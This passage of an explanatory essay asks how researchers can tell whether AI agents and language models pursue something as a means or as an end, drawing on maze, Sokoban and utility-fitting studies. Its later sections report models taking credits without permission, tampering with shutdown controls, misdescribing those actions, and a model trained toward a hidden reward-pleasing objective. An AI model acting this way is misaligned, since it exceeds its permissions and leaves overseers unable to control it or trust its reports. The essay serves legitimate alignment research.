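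The newer experiments by Arghal and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by changing the grid instead of adding a reassuring sentence. GPT-OSS-20B fetched the key far less often once they had removed the door, so it had pursued the key mostly because it needed it. The researchers also detected no difference in the model's performance when they rotated or reflected grids or swapped the start and the goal, so its moves adjust to where the goal is. But the goal square was always worth reaching in these experiments. Telling the model halfway through a run that the goal had moved to a different square would test whether it stops pursuing a key that only the old goal required.

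### More than one reason

Ward and colleagues added the rule about sets of outcomes because agents often have several reasons for what they do. In their example, Alice gives money to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, none of which would be enough by itself. Suppose that each is worth 4 to her and the donation costs her 5. Donating leaves her 12 − 5 = 7 better off. If she were certain to get the tax deduction anyway, not donating would leave her only 4 better off, so she would still donate. The same is true of the other two benefits, so someone who guaranteed the benefits one at a time would conclude that she intended none of them. If she were certain to get any two, not donating would leave her 8 better off and she would keep her money.

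The agent that ran past the coin could have wanted both the coin and the end of the level. A test can account for this by guaranteeing several outcomes together, but ten possible outcomes already have 1,023 combinations. Ward and colleagues consider it infeasible to check all of them, even in CoinRun.

Mixed motives can also make a terminal value look merely instrumental. Suppose the agent that gets 4.5 for the key and 5 for the chest must make a trip that subtracts 6. It goes, because the key and chest together are worth more than 6. If we guarantee it the chest, the key alone isn't worth the trip, so the agent stays at S. It gives up the key once the chest is secure, as an agent that wanted only the chest would, even though about half of what it gained from the trip came from the key itself.

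We can avoid this mistake by varying the cost of the trip and finding the most the agent will pay:

| What the agent is rewarded for | Most it will pay for the trip | Most it will pay if we guarantee the chest |
|---|---|---|
| Chest 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Key 4.5, chest 5 | 9 | 4.5 |

The last column gives the terminal value of the key, and the difference between the two columns gives its instrumental value. This assumes the two values add up. An agent might like having a key more when it needs one, as people may like a frying pan more when they have something to cook. It would then give up more for the key in the first column only, and that extra liking would be counted as instrumental value.

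### Changes the agent hasn't learned about

An agent can't respond to a change that it doesn't know about. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, describe a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. It can try to go left or right, but because of ice it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

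0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenter makes the cheese nine times as likely to be on the left, these two numbers change places. A mouse that wants cheese should now go left, provided it has found out about the change, perhaps over many rounds. If the experimenter moves the cheese for a single round without any sign that the mouse could detect, it will go right however much it wants cheese.

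A second test is to change the ice. Suppose the cheese is still usually on the right, but the mouse now slips three quarters of the time, so it is more likely to end up on the right if it tries to go left. A mouse that knows this and switches to trying left must care about more than the movement itself. If it also follows the cheese when the cheese moves, being on the right was only a means. If it tries to get to the right wherever the cheese is, we have some reason to think it values that square for itself.

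Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They point out that many systems don't meet this definition once they are built. If we rewired a heater to cool the room, its thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, although the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known. Similarly, a network with frozen weights will keep its policy, although training in the altered world would have produced a different one. Under their definition, the agent is usually the whole training process, not the finished network.

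A trained network can still change its behavior when something visible changes. The second CoinRun agent did so when the coin moved, because it had trained on levels with coins in many places. But it could not respond if the developers silently reduced the reward for coins to zero, so we could not infer from its unchanged behavior whether it valued coins or running.

Agents that do keep learning may respond slowly. Suppose the caching agent already knows the chest is empty, and after each trip to K it moves its value for going to the key a tenth of the way towards what it now expects there. The value falls from 9 to 8.1, then to 7.29, and drops below 1 only after 21 trips. If the key itself gave a reward of 4.5, the value would level off at 4.5 and the agent would never stop. The two agents would look the same on the first few trips. Waiting longer distinguishes them, but the extra learning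 may change the values the experimenter wants to measure, as with the persistence test.

Long practice with a means may make an agent less responsive to changes in the end, as it does in rats. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found something similar in models told to switch goals. The longer the models had spent on an instrumental phase, the further their stated goals strayed from the assigned one.

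*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a version of the rat experiment for agents built on language models. After an agent has learned to earn an outcome, the experimenter either sets the outcome's reward to zero, unannounced, in a separate phase or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The two methods complement each other because an agent that ignores the unannounced change may not have noticed it, while one that responds to the announcement may just be following what sounds like an instruction.

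The paper also discusses a disagreement about why some psychiatric patients do badly on these tests. Gillan and colleagues attributed this to weak goal-directed control and too much reliance on habit. But the patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome, and someone who doesn't remember that a lever produces food has no reason to stop pressing it when they no longer want the food. De Wit and colleagues think the evidence better supports a problem with goal-directed control than an excess of habit. The tasks are also simple enough to solve in many ways, so the paper argues that an agent's behaviour alone is little evidence of which explanation is correct.

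## What can be learned from inside the network?

Behavioural tests change the world and observe how the agent responds, so they can mislead us if the agent doesn't notice the change. Looking inside the network is a more direct way to find out why the agent goes to the key. Suppose some pattern of activity in the network represents the chest, and the network uses that pattern to compute how attractive the key is. If we altered the pattern to represent no chest, the key should lose its attraction, even with the real chest still in view.

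This gives us an internal criterion. A value is instrumental if the network computes its pull from a representation of the end, so that altering the representation alters pursuit of the means. The planner from the last section meets this criterion because it calculates the key's value of 9 from the chest's prize of 10 each time it chooses. The caching agent doesn't, because its stored 9 is no longer connected to the chest. Failing the criterion therefore shows only that the key's pull doesn't currently depend on the chest, not that the key is a terminal value.

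### Reading activations and changing them

A trained network's weights stay the same from one input to the next, but each input produces new *activations*, the numbers that the network's units pass to one another. To train a probe, investigators run the agent in many mazes, record its activations, and label each recording with a fact, such as whether there is a chest to the left. The probe learns to predict the label from the activations. A *linear* probe only multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, so it can't do much computation of its own. If it predicts well in new mazes, the activations contain the information.

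Even if a probe can find information about a chest in the network's activations, the network may not use that information. If every chest stands beside a torch, a probe for chests may be detecting torches. Or the network may represent the chest in one layer but not use it in later ones. To test for use, we need an *intervention*, in which we change the activations, let the network finish its computation, and see whether the agent acts differently. If we overwrite "chest on the left" with "chest on the right", an agent holding a key should turn right. A random change of the same size shouldn't have this effect. If it does, we may just be disrupting the network.

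### Two goals in one agent

It isn't obvious where in an agent to look for its values. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated value. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In training, the coin had always been next to a wall at the end of the level, and the critic seemed to have learned to respond to the wall.

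The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent guided by the critic would have stopped there or come back. The actual agent went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got that far. The researchers conclude that the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall.

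Calling the wall the critic's goal may be too strong. The critic predicts reward, and in training, reaching the wall meant that a reward of 10 was about to arrive. Its high estimate at the wall is a forecast based on the wrong feature, which needn't mean that any part of the agent wants walls. Either way, this agent didn't act on its critic's estimates.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies another agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained, a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

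The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the top-right corner. Three distances were enough to predict its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps. A planner's choice would depend on the steps, so the mouse's behavior looks more like the result of an attraction that becomes active when cheese appears close, as shard theory would predict.

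About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly lines up with the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose activity followed the cheese. To test whether the network used them, they replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, although the 11% suggests that they also carry something else. We shouldn't expect a different location to change the move every time, because both locations may lie in the same direction from the fork, and the mouse sometimes ignores cheese.

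The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting one of the 32,768 activations at this stage to a high value. The mouse often went towards the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. In 13 by 13 mazes, moves along the path to the target had an average probability (geometric mean) of 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

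By the internal criterion, the mouse's moves along a corridor are means to reaching the cheese, at least in mazes where it goes for the cheese. But these edits change where the cheese seems to be, not how much the mouse wants it. Mini and colleagues also recorded how the activations differed with and without cheese. When they subtracted that difference while the mouse was choosing, it went for the cheese much less. The subtraction may not have weakened a desire for cheese, since it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding the difference instead didn't make the mouse any keener.

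### Plans in Sokoban agents

The puzzle game Sokoban is closer to our example than a mouse walking to cheese, which involves no intermediate object like the key. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. To push a box left, the player must first walk round to its right side, and may also have to move another box out of the way.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a type of Sokoban agent that has no built-in planner or world model. Its network runs the same three layers three times before each move, and it learned to play by trial and error. For each square, they trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if either happened. Probes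 that read the network's activations did far better than probes that read the board itself, so the network had already computed much of what the predictions required.

Together, the predictions for the squares formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes changed as the network ran. In one level, the network began with a short route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions became more accurate during the wait.

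The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. Using what the probes had learned, they edited the network to mark the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use and to mark the start of the long route with the direction to take. When they edited one layer at a time, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size worked in about 30% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels. Disruption to the network may therefore explain some of the successes, but it can't easily explain a rate of 99%.

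Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and found a plan inside it that predicted moves about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute before the agent committed to a course of action.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how such a plan arises. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels hold parts of routes, and that they could read these without a probe. When they erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen route channels.

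They also compared edits to these channels with edits based on probes. When they tried to change the agent's next move, editing the channels for box movements worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They think the probes had partly relied on channels that merely tended to be active at the same time as the relevant ones, much as a probe for chests might rely on torches.

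The network builds routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and weakens it so that another can take over. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. In one level, the researchers made the activity at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall.

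Whether a push becomes part of the plan therefore depends on whether the network represents it as connecting a box to a target, which is close to what the internal criterion requires of a means. The edit at the wall changed where the network represented pushes as leading, and the plan changed with it. A more direct test would be to change the target's location in the network's representation and see whether the agent pushes the box to the new place.

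### Maps and plans in a language model

Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe identified only 39.1% of squares correctly, while a probe with an extra layer identified 75.7%. The model may store the map in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the larger probe may be doing some of the computation itself.

The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from activations just before and just after the model wrote out its reasoning. The decoder had to predict all ten moves at once, so it couldn't guess each move from the one before. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after. However, it was better at getting the first five moves all right before the reasoning, though it did so only 7.3% of the time. The probe's accuracy at reading the map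 also fell, from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representation away from its surroundings and towards the next move.

The model has usually chosen a move by the time it finishes reasoning, so it isn't surprising that the next move becomes easier to decode. The figures from before the reasoning are more informative about planning. They are higher than the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% for the next move and 0.1% for all of the first five. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because a decoder could do better just by learning that moves tend to repeat, as paths to a goal often go straight for several squares.

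The interventions were less successful. The researchers copied activations from one grid to another that had the model or the goal in a different position and required a different move. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change it, and left it unchanged in all 144 attempts where both grids required the same move. But replacing every layer's activations for the text of the grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, so we can't infer from this which representation the model used.

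### An experiment with the key and the chest

None of these experiments tests whether an agent wants a key as a means of opening a chest, but similar methods could. The following is a proposal for how to test this.

We would start with an agent trained in mazes with keys and chests, and look for the activations that track each kind of object. To check that we had found the right ones, we would give the agent a key and edit the chest activations to represent the chest in a new position. The agent should head there. If it didn't, we could learn nothing from its failure to respond to later edits.

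We would then put the agent at S without a key and vary the reward we offer it for staying there, to find the most it would give up to get the key. Next, we would erase the chest from the network's representation, leave the real chest in place, and repeat the measurement. In a separate trial, we would keep the chest in the representation and change only where the network represents the key.

| Why the agent goes for the key | If we erase the chest inside the network | If we move the key inside the network |
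|---|---|---|
| It wants only the chest | It stops going for the key | It heads for the new position |
| It wants both the key and the chest | It still goes, but will give up less | It heads for the new position |
| The key attracts it whether or not there is a chest | It goes as before | It heads for the new position |
| It has memorised a route | It goes as before | It follows the old route |

In the first two cases, the most the agent will give up should fall by as much as it did when we guaranteed the chest, from 9 to 0 or from 9 to 4.5.

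An agent might stop going for the key because our edit damaged the network. We could check this by making the reverse edit, adding a chest to the network's representation of a maze that has a key but no chest. If the agent then went for the key, damage would be an unlikely explanation for why it had stopped.

The experiment could show that the agent's attraction to the key depends on the chest. If it doesn't, the agent might want the key for its own sake, have a cached value for it, or have a habit of approaching keys. The successor agent might also still approach the key, because its forecast from S would include the chest unless our edit also changed the stored reward. Distinguishing a cached value from a terminal one would still require further learning in mazes without chests.

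### Ends we can't find or edit

Even from a clear positive result, we would learn only about the key, not about the chest, which the agent might want to open only because that ends the level. The Sokoban agents have the same ambiguity. In training, Taufeeque and colleagues' agent received a reward of 1 for each box it put on a target and 10 for finishing the level. Its plans lead to the targets, but we can't tell from that whether it values having boxes on targets or only finishing. Editing a representation of finishing the level could only show that one more thing is a means, as with guaranteeing an outcome.

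A negative result would be weaker evidence, because we might have missed part of the representation. The maze network also tracked the cheese outside the 11 channels. If an agent had similar extra representations of the chest, it might keep going for the key after we erased the chest from every channel we knew about.

Sometimes an agent's preference may have no separate representation in the network. Each step reduced the Sokoban agent's reward by 0.1 in training, and the agent generally prefers short routes. Yet Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activity along a route doesn't get weaker as the route gets longer. The network extends every route at a limited speed, so a short route usually connects a box to a target first and suppresses the alternatives. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The agent's preference for short routes comes from this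 timing, and no activation represents a route's length or total step penalty.

An agent's attraction to keys could arise in a similar way. It might depend on the chest through many small effects spread across the network, with no single pattern of activity that we could identify as representing the chest and erase. We could not then use the internal criterion to tell whether the key was a means.

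## Do language models treat some things as means to others?

Unlike the maze and Sokoban agents, a language model can generate explanations for its actions. If we ask why it fetched the key, its answer will probably be that the key opens the door. That may be why it fetched the key, but it could generate the same answer even if something else had caused the action.

Models' accounts sometimes don't match what they did. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave language models office tasks to carry out on a computer. One Gemini model moved credits out of another team's budget without permission and called this a "finance-approved credit transfer". Another altered the controls that were about to shut down a training run, and reported that it had avoided bypassing them. The paper doesn't claim that either model meant to deceive anyone. It scores each run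 by the state in which the model left the computer, and treats written reasoning as "defeasible evidence" of why a model acted.

A model's apparent values also depend on its role. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked a model to choose between outcomes as different American politicians. Its preferences as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its preferences as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its preferences as Donald Trump. The weights were the same each time, so any claim about what a language model values needs to specify the role it is playing. Most of the experiments below use the default role of an AI assistant.

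### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The models had to answer A or B. For each pair they used, the researchers asked the model 20 times, ten in each order, and counted how often it chose each outcome.

They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. A model doesn't always give the same answer, so they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², as if the model drew a slightly different utility each time. The predicted probability that it chooses *x* over *y* is

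P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into about 84%. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the model should choose the first 84% of the time.

The utilities were a better fit for larger models. In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of the GPT-4o choices they had left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random.

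These utilities are closer to a value function than to a reward function, and they are not terminal values. The question asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, so the model may rate an outcome highly because of what usually follows from it.

To see whether models rate some states as means to others, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios. Each has two starting states, two end states, and a probability of getting from each start to each end. They obtained the model's utilities for the four states, then looked for rewards at the two end states whose value function best fit those utilities. They call the remaining mismatch the *instrumentality loss*.

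Suppose people with a key open a chest 70% of the time, and people without one open it 20% of the time. The utilities in this table are invented, and there is no discounting.

| State | Model's utility | Value with realistic probabilities | Value with the probabilities swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest open | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chest still shut | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holding a key | 7 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
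| No key | 2 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

With the realistic probabilities, rewards of 10 and 0 fit all four utilities exactly, so the loss is zero. If a model also valued keys for their own sake, it might rate holding one at 9, and no pair of rewards would fit exactly. With the probabilities swapped, any rewards that favour an open chest make starting without a key better, so they can't match this model's ratings.

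The loss was substantially lower for more capable models, as measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It was much higher when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, so not just any four ratings would produce the good fit.

So larger models rate these states roughly as a person would who wanted the ends and knew how to achieve them. It is less clear whether they derive their ratings of the means from their ratings of the ends. The caching agent would pass the same test, because its stored value for the key matches the value of what the key used to lead to. A language model is trained on many sentences in which people approve of hard work, and it could have learned to rate hard work highly without connecting it to promotions.

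The control with unrealistic probabilities doesn't settle this. If the researchers changed the probabilities only in their own calculation, the model had no reason to change its ratings. If they told the model about the change, a model that plans would have revised its ratings to match and the loss would have stayed low, so the high loss would be evidence against planning. A more direct test would be to describe a firm that promotes its laziest staff and check whether the model lowers its rating of hard work there while its rating of promotion stays the same.

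The test also takes for granted which states are ends. It allows rewards only at the end states, so a promotion counts as an end even if the model rates promotions highly only because they bring money.

### How stable are the preferences?

We can sort a model's preferences into means and ends only if they are fairly stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that they are. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions from international opinion surveys, then reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys.

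Khan and colleagues also report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model is allowed to say it is indifferent. This is a serious objection, because a forced choice can produce a ranking even when the model has no preference.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues noticed that when a model had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to give the same letter whichever outcome the letter stood for. GPT-4o usually said A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually said B. They interpret this as how the models express indifference when forced to choose. Averaging over both orders of the outcomes turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices much better. However, averaging would also help if the model had a real preference and a separate bias towards one letter, so the improvement doesn't show that repeating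 a letter expresses indifference.

They also checked whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept the same utilities when the questions were translated into six other languages, reworded, given relabelled options or placed after long extracts from software projects. The utilities remained closely correlated, which shows that the wording matters little in these forced-choice questions. But because every version still forced the model to choose, the checks don't answer the objection to that format.

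*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) questions whether a model has only one ranking of outcomes. Suppose a model chooses *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, each at least half the time. If it has one ranking and its choices are equally noisy for every outcome, it should choose *x* over *z* at least as often as it makes either of those choices. GPT-OSS-20B broke this rule on a set of moral dilemmas, and the paper concludes that random noise would not produce the pattern of its inconsistencies.

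A model can break the rule and still have the kind of utilities described in *Utility Engineering*, because Mazeika and colleagues let the utilities of some outcomes vary more than others. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. A model with these utilities would have a single ranking, but it would break the rule by choosing *x* over *y* 92% of the time, *y* over *z* 58% of the time, and *x* over *z* only 65% of the time.

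It is still plausible that a model has several rankings, since the same weights can answer as Sanders or as Trump. That would complicate the instrumentality test, because if the model judged hard work by one ranking and promotion by another, a mismatch between the two ratings would not show that it values hard work for itself.

### Will a model work for what it prefers?

If a model values an outcome, it should have a reason to do whatever brings that outcome about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models. The study first fitted utilities to each model's choices about political policies and about how many lives to save from various countries, religions and animal species. On average, the utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

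They then asked each model to enter a writing competition. It had to write an essay, an abstract for a grant proposal or a report on a technical incident, or translate a Chinese text into English. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing what the sponsor had offered.

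| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first entry | Combinations of model and task with a reliable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Told to make an effort or not | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models could write better, since they did so when the prompt stressed how important it was to perform well. But they didn't use better writing as a means to the outcomes they had said they preferred.

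Other possible explanations are that the models did not believe in the sponsor, or thought that a little more polish would not change who won. But text about consequences did affect their work in one case. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the judges preferred the entry to one written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. The models might have written badly in order to lose and so prevent the harm, which would make bad writing a means. Or training may have made them respond half-heartedly to any harmful subject, regardless of who would win.

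We could tell these apart by guaranteeing the outcome, as in the insensitivity test. We would keep the same harmful cause in the prompt but add that the sponsor will fund it whoever wins. A model that had been trying to lose would then have no reason to write badly, while one that was only reacting to the subject would write as badly as before.

Mazeika and colleagues found a closer link between preferences and behaviour. When they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting only answers a question about preferences. The competition tested whether the model would do something else to get what it had chosen, as treating something as a means requires.

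### Shortcuts that stop being useful

The best evidence that language models treat some things as means to others comes from their behavior in the office tasks of *Instrumental Choices*. In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because a team is running out of credits. The model is supposed to scale down some services and ask for an extension, but it can take credits from another team instead. In a second task, the model has to finish an analysis before its virtual machine shuts down, and it can tamper with the shutdown controls to get more time. Taking resources and resisting shutdown are standard examples of actions that would help an agent achieve almost any goal.

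Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran ten models three times on each of eight versions of seven tasks, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%).

Two Gemini models account for 66.3% of these cases, and three of the seven tasks account for 84.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. The averages below therefore mostly describe a few models on a few tasks.

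There were 210 runs of each version. The researchers report the differences in percentage points, from which we can work out the number of runs:

| What changed | Shortcuts before | Shortcuts after | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official route no longer works | 4 | 37 | +15.7 |
| The policy permits the shortcut | 4 | 17 | +6.2 |
| The policy is vague about the shortcut | 4 | 14 | +4.8 |
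| The task becomes critical | 4 | 4 | 0.0 |
| The critical task also gets an existential framing | 4 | 3 | −0.5 |
| A permitted shortcut stops being useful | 17 | 1 | −7.6 |

The last row is a persistence test. The policy permits the shortcut in both versions, but the shortcut helps complete the task in only one. If the models had valued collecting credits or disabling shutdown controls for their own sake, they would have had as much reason to do so when the shortcut didn't help. They almost never did, so whatever attracted them to the shortcut depended on its being useful.

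The test avoids one weakness of the earlier experiments with keys, because the model doesn't have to discover that the shortcut is useless. In the budget task, for example, the experimenter can write in the policy that the transfer doesn't affect success. A smaller problem is that the model might take this as a hint to leave the transfer alone. The experimenter could check for this by letting the model find out for itself, perhaps from a budget tool that shows the same shortfall after a trial transfer.

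The result also bears on whether models want to keep running. In thirty of the runs with a useless shortcut, the virtual machine was about to shut down, and a model tampered with the controls in at most one of them. An agent that valued staying on for its own sake would have had a reason to tamper even if this didn't help with the analysis. But a model may not think of the machine as itself, so this is only weak evidence about how it would respond to a threat to its own existence.

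Both versions in the last row permitted the shortcut, so they don't show why models break rules. The first row is more relevant. Its policy forbade the shortcut, and the models took it far more often when nothing else would complete the task. We would expect this if they wanted to complete the task and saw the shortcut as a way to do it. But a blocked route might also have led them to try every tool they could find. The researchers add that the size of the effect is specific to how these tasks block the official route.

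Raising the stakes had no effect, as we would expect if the shortcut added little to the chance of success. If the shortcut raises that chance by Δ*p* and success is worth *V*, taking it is worth Δ*p* × *V*. The models completed the task in 98.9% of runs in which the official route was open, so Δ*p* was close to zero and multiplying *V* by ten would hardly have changed the result. The researchers raised the stakes only with the official route open. Raising them with the route blocked would be a fairer test of whether the value of the end affects how readily models take the shortcut.

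What the models wrote mostly fits this account. The researchers had three language models review the 86 cases. One reviewer, Kimi K2.6, was also among the ten models tested. The reviewers found that three cases were probably quirks of the scoring, and that in 78 of the other 83 the model had linked the shortcut to its task. In 74, it had tried the official route first. Nobody has established that these classifications match human judgement. A model's stated link could also be an excuse added afterwards, as with the "finance-approved" transfer. The explanation is more credible here because, if it is right, models should stop taking the shortcut when it is useless, and they did.

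In two runs of the budget task, models treated the same means differently. The official route left both models 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GPT-5.5 may have cared less than GLM-5.1 about finishing, or more about the policy. We can't tell which from one run, and following the policy could also be a means or an end.

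In a follow-up, the researchers repeated three tasks with the official route blocked, using only the two Gemini models. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers gave them an approved way to report the problem, which counted as completing the task. It also fell to 4 when the researchers reminded them of the policy but gave them no new way to finish. The first drop therefore doesn't show that the models wanted the shortcut only as a way to finish, because they may have been responding to a reminder that it was off limits.

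Outside experiments, nobody can rerun events with the shortcut made useless. When the evaluation organisation METR investigated a real incident involving AI agents in August 2026, it had to infer the agents' motives from records of what they did and wrote.

### Teaching a model what earns reward

If a model does something only because it believes this will earn a reward, then changing its beliefs about reward should change its behavior, even without training on the new behavior. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model that can be used to test this. They trained it on invented documents describing about fifty quirks of reward models, the systems that score a language model's responses during training. One supposed quirk was that reward models give recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. They then trained the model to act on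 most of these quirks, but left a few out of this training.

The finished model also showed quirks that the researchers had deliberately never rewarded, though it had read that reward models liked them. Separate habits for each rewarded quirk would not have spread to these new ones, but an aim of pleasing reward models would, because the model could combine that aim with whatever it believed would please them.

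The model may instead have learned to do whatever the documents described, without aiming for a high score, which would also explain the result. It had also read about all the quirks before anyone trained it to act on them, so its behaviour on the held-back quirks shows that it used an existing belief, not that it would respond to a new one. If the instrumental explanation is right, the model should leave chocolate out of its recipes if it comes to believe that reward models no longer favour chocolate, whereas a model that had come to like chocolate in recipes would keep adding it.

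The researchers set out to give the model this aim. If we accept the instrumental explanation, they have shown that training can produce a language model whose behavior depends on its beliefs about what leads to reward, but they haven't shown whether ordinary training does so.

### Ends that come with the prompt

Language models do treat some things as means, at least when they carry out tasks. But the user supplied the end in the office tasks, as when GPT-4 tried to get someone to say "banana". The models pursued credits for the sake of the task, and we don't know why they pursued the task. They might want to finish whatever they have started, to do what the user wants, or to produce the kind of response that training rewarded. All three would lead to the same behaviour while the task lasts.

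An experimenter could separate some of these by cancelling the task halfway through. A model aiming to satisfy the user should stop, while one aiming to fix the budget for its own sake would have a reason to carry on. If it stopped, we would still have to ask whether satisfying the user was a means to something else.

Fitted utilities are limited evidence of terminal values, although they cover outcomes that no user has asked for. They include whatever the model associates with an outcome's consequences, and in the writing competition the models did no extra work to bring about the outcomes they ranked highest. GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to a useless key looks more like a terminal value, though a prompt that emphasised keys may explain it.

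## What goes wrong when a means is taken for an end?

Suppose a designer wants the agent to open the chest but also rewards it for having the key. A single bonus for picking up the key does little harm while the chest is there, because the agent still gains by going on to open it. A bonus of *b* for every step it holds the key is more dangerous. Opening the chest is worth 10 and ends the episode, but holding the key forever is worth

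*b* + 0.9*b* + 0.9²*b* + … = *b* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*b*.

If *b* is more than 1, the agent will fetch the key and never open the chest. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding the key forever would be worth 100*b*, so any bonus above 0.1 would have the same effect. A smaller mistake is therefore enough to divert a more far-sighted agent.

### Three states and a small mistake

Marklund and colleagues use an even simpler world to show how small the mistake can be. It has a common state with reward 0, a penalty state with reward −1 and a high-reward state with a large reward, *M*. In the common and penalty states, the agent chooses at each step whether to stay or move. If it tries to move from the common state, it reaches the penalty state with a small probability ε and otherwise remains where it is. Moving from the penalty state always leads to the high-reward state, which always leads back to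 the common state.

Rewards are not discounted, and the best policy is the one with the highest average reward per step over a very long run. Suppose *M* is 20 and ε is 1 in 100. An agent that always moves spends about 100 steps in the common state, one in the costly state and one in the best-paid state, then starts again. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 per round of 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step. The worst policy is to stay in the costly state, which earns −1 a step.

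Suppose the designer mistakenly assigns the costly state a reward of 1 instead of −1. Staying there then earns 1 a step, while always moving earns (1 + 20) / 102, or about 0.21 a step. An agent that maximises the mistaken reward will stay in the costly state, where its true reward is −1 a step. Any assigned reward above about 0.2 would have the same effect.

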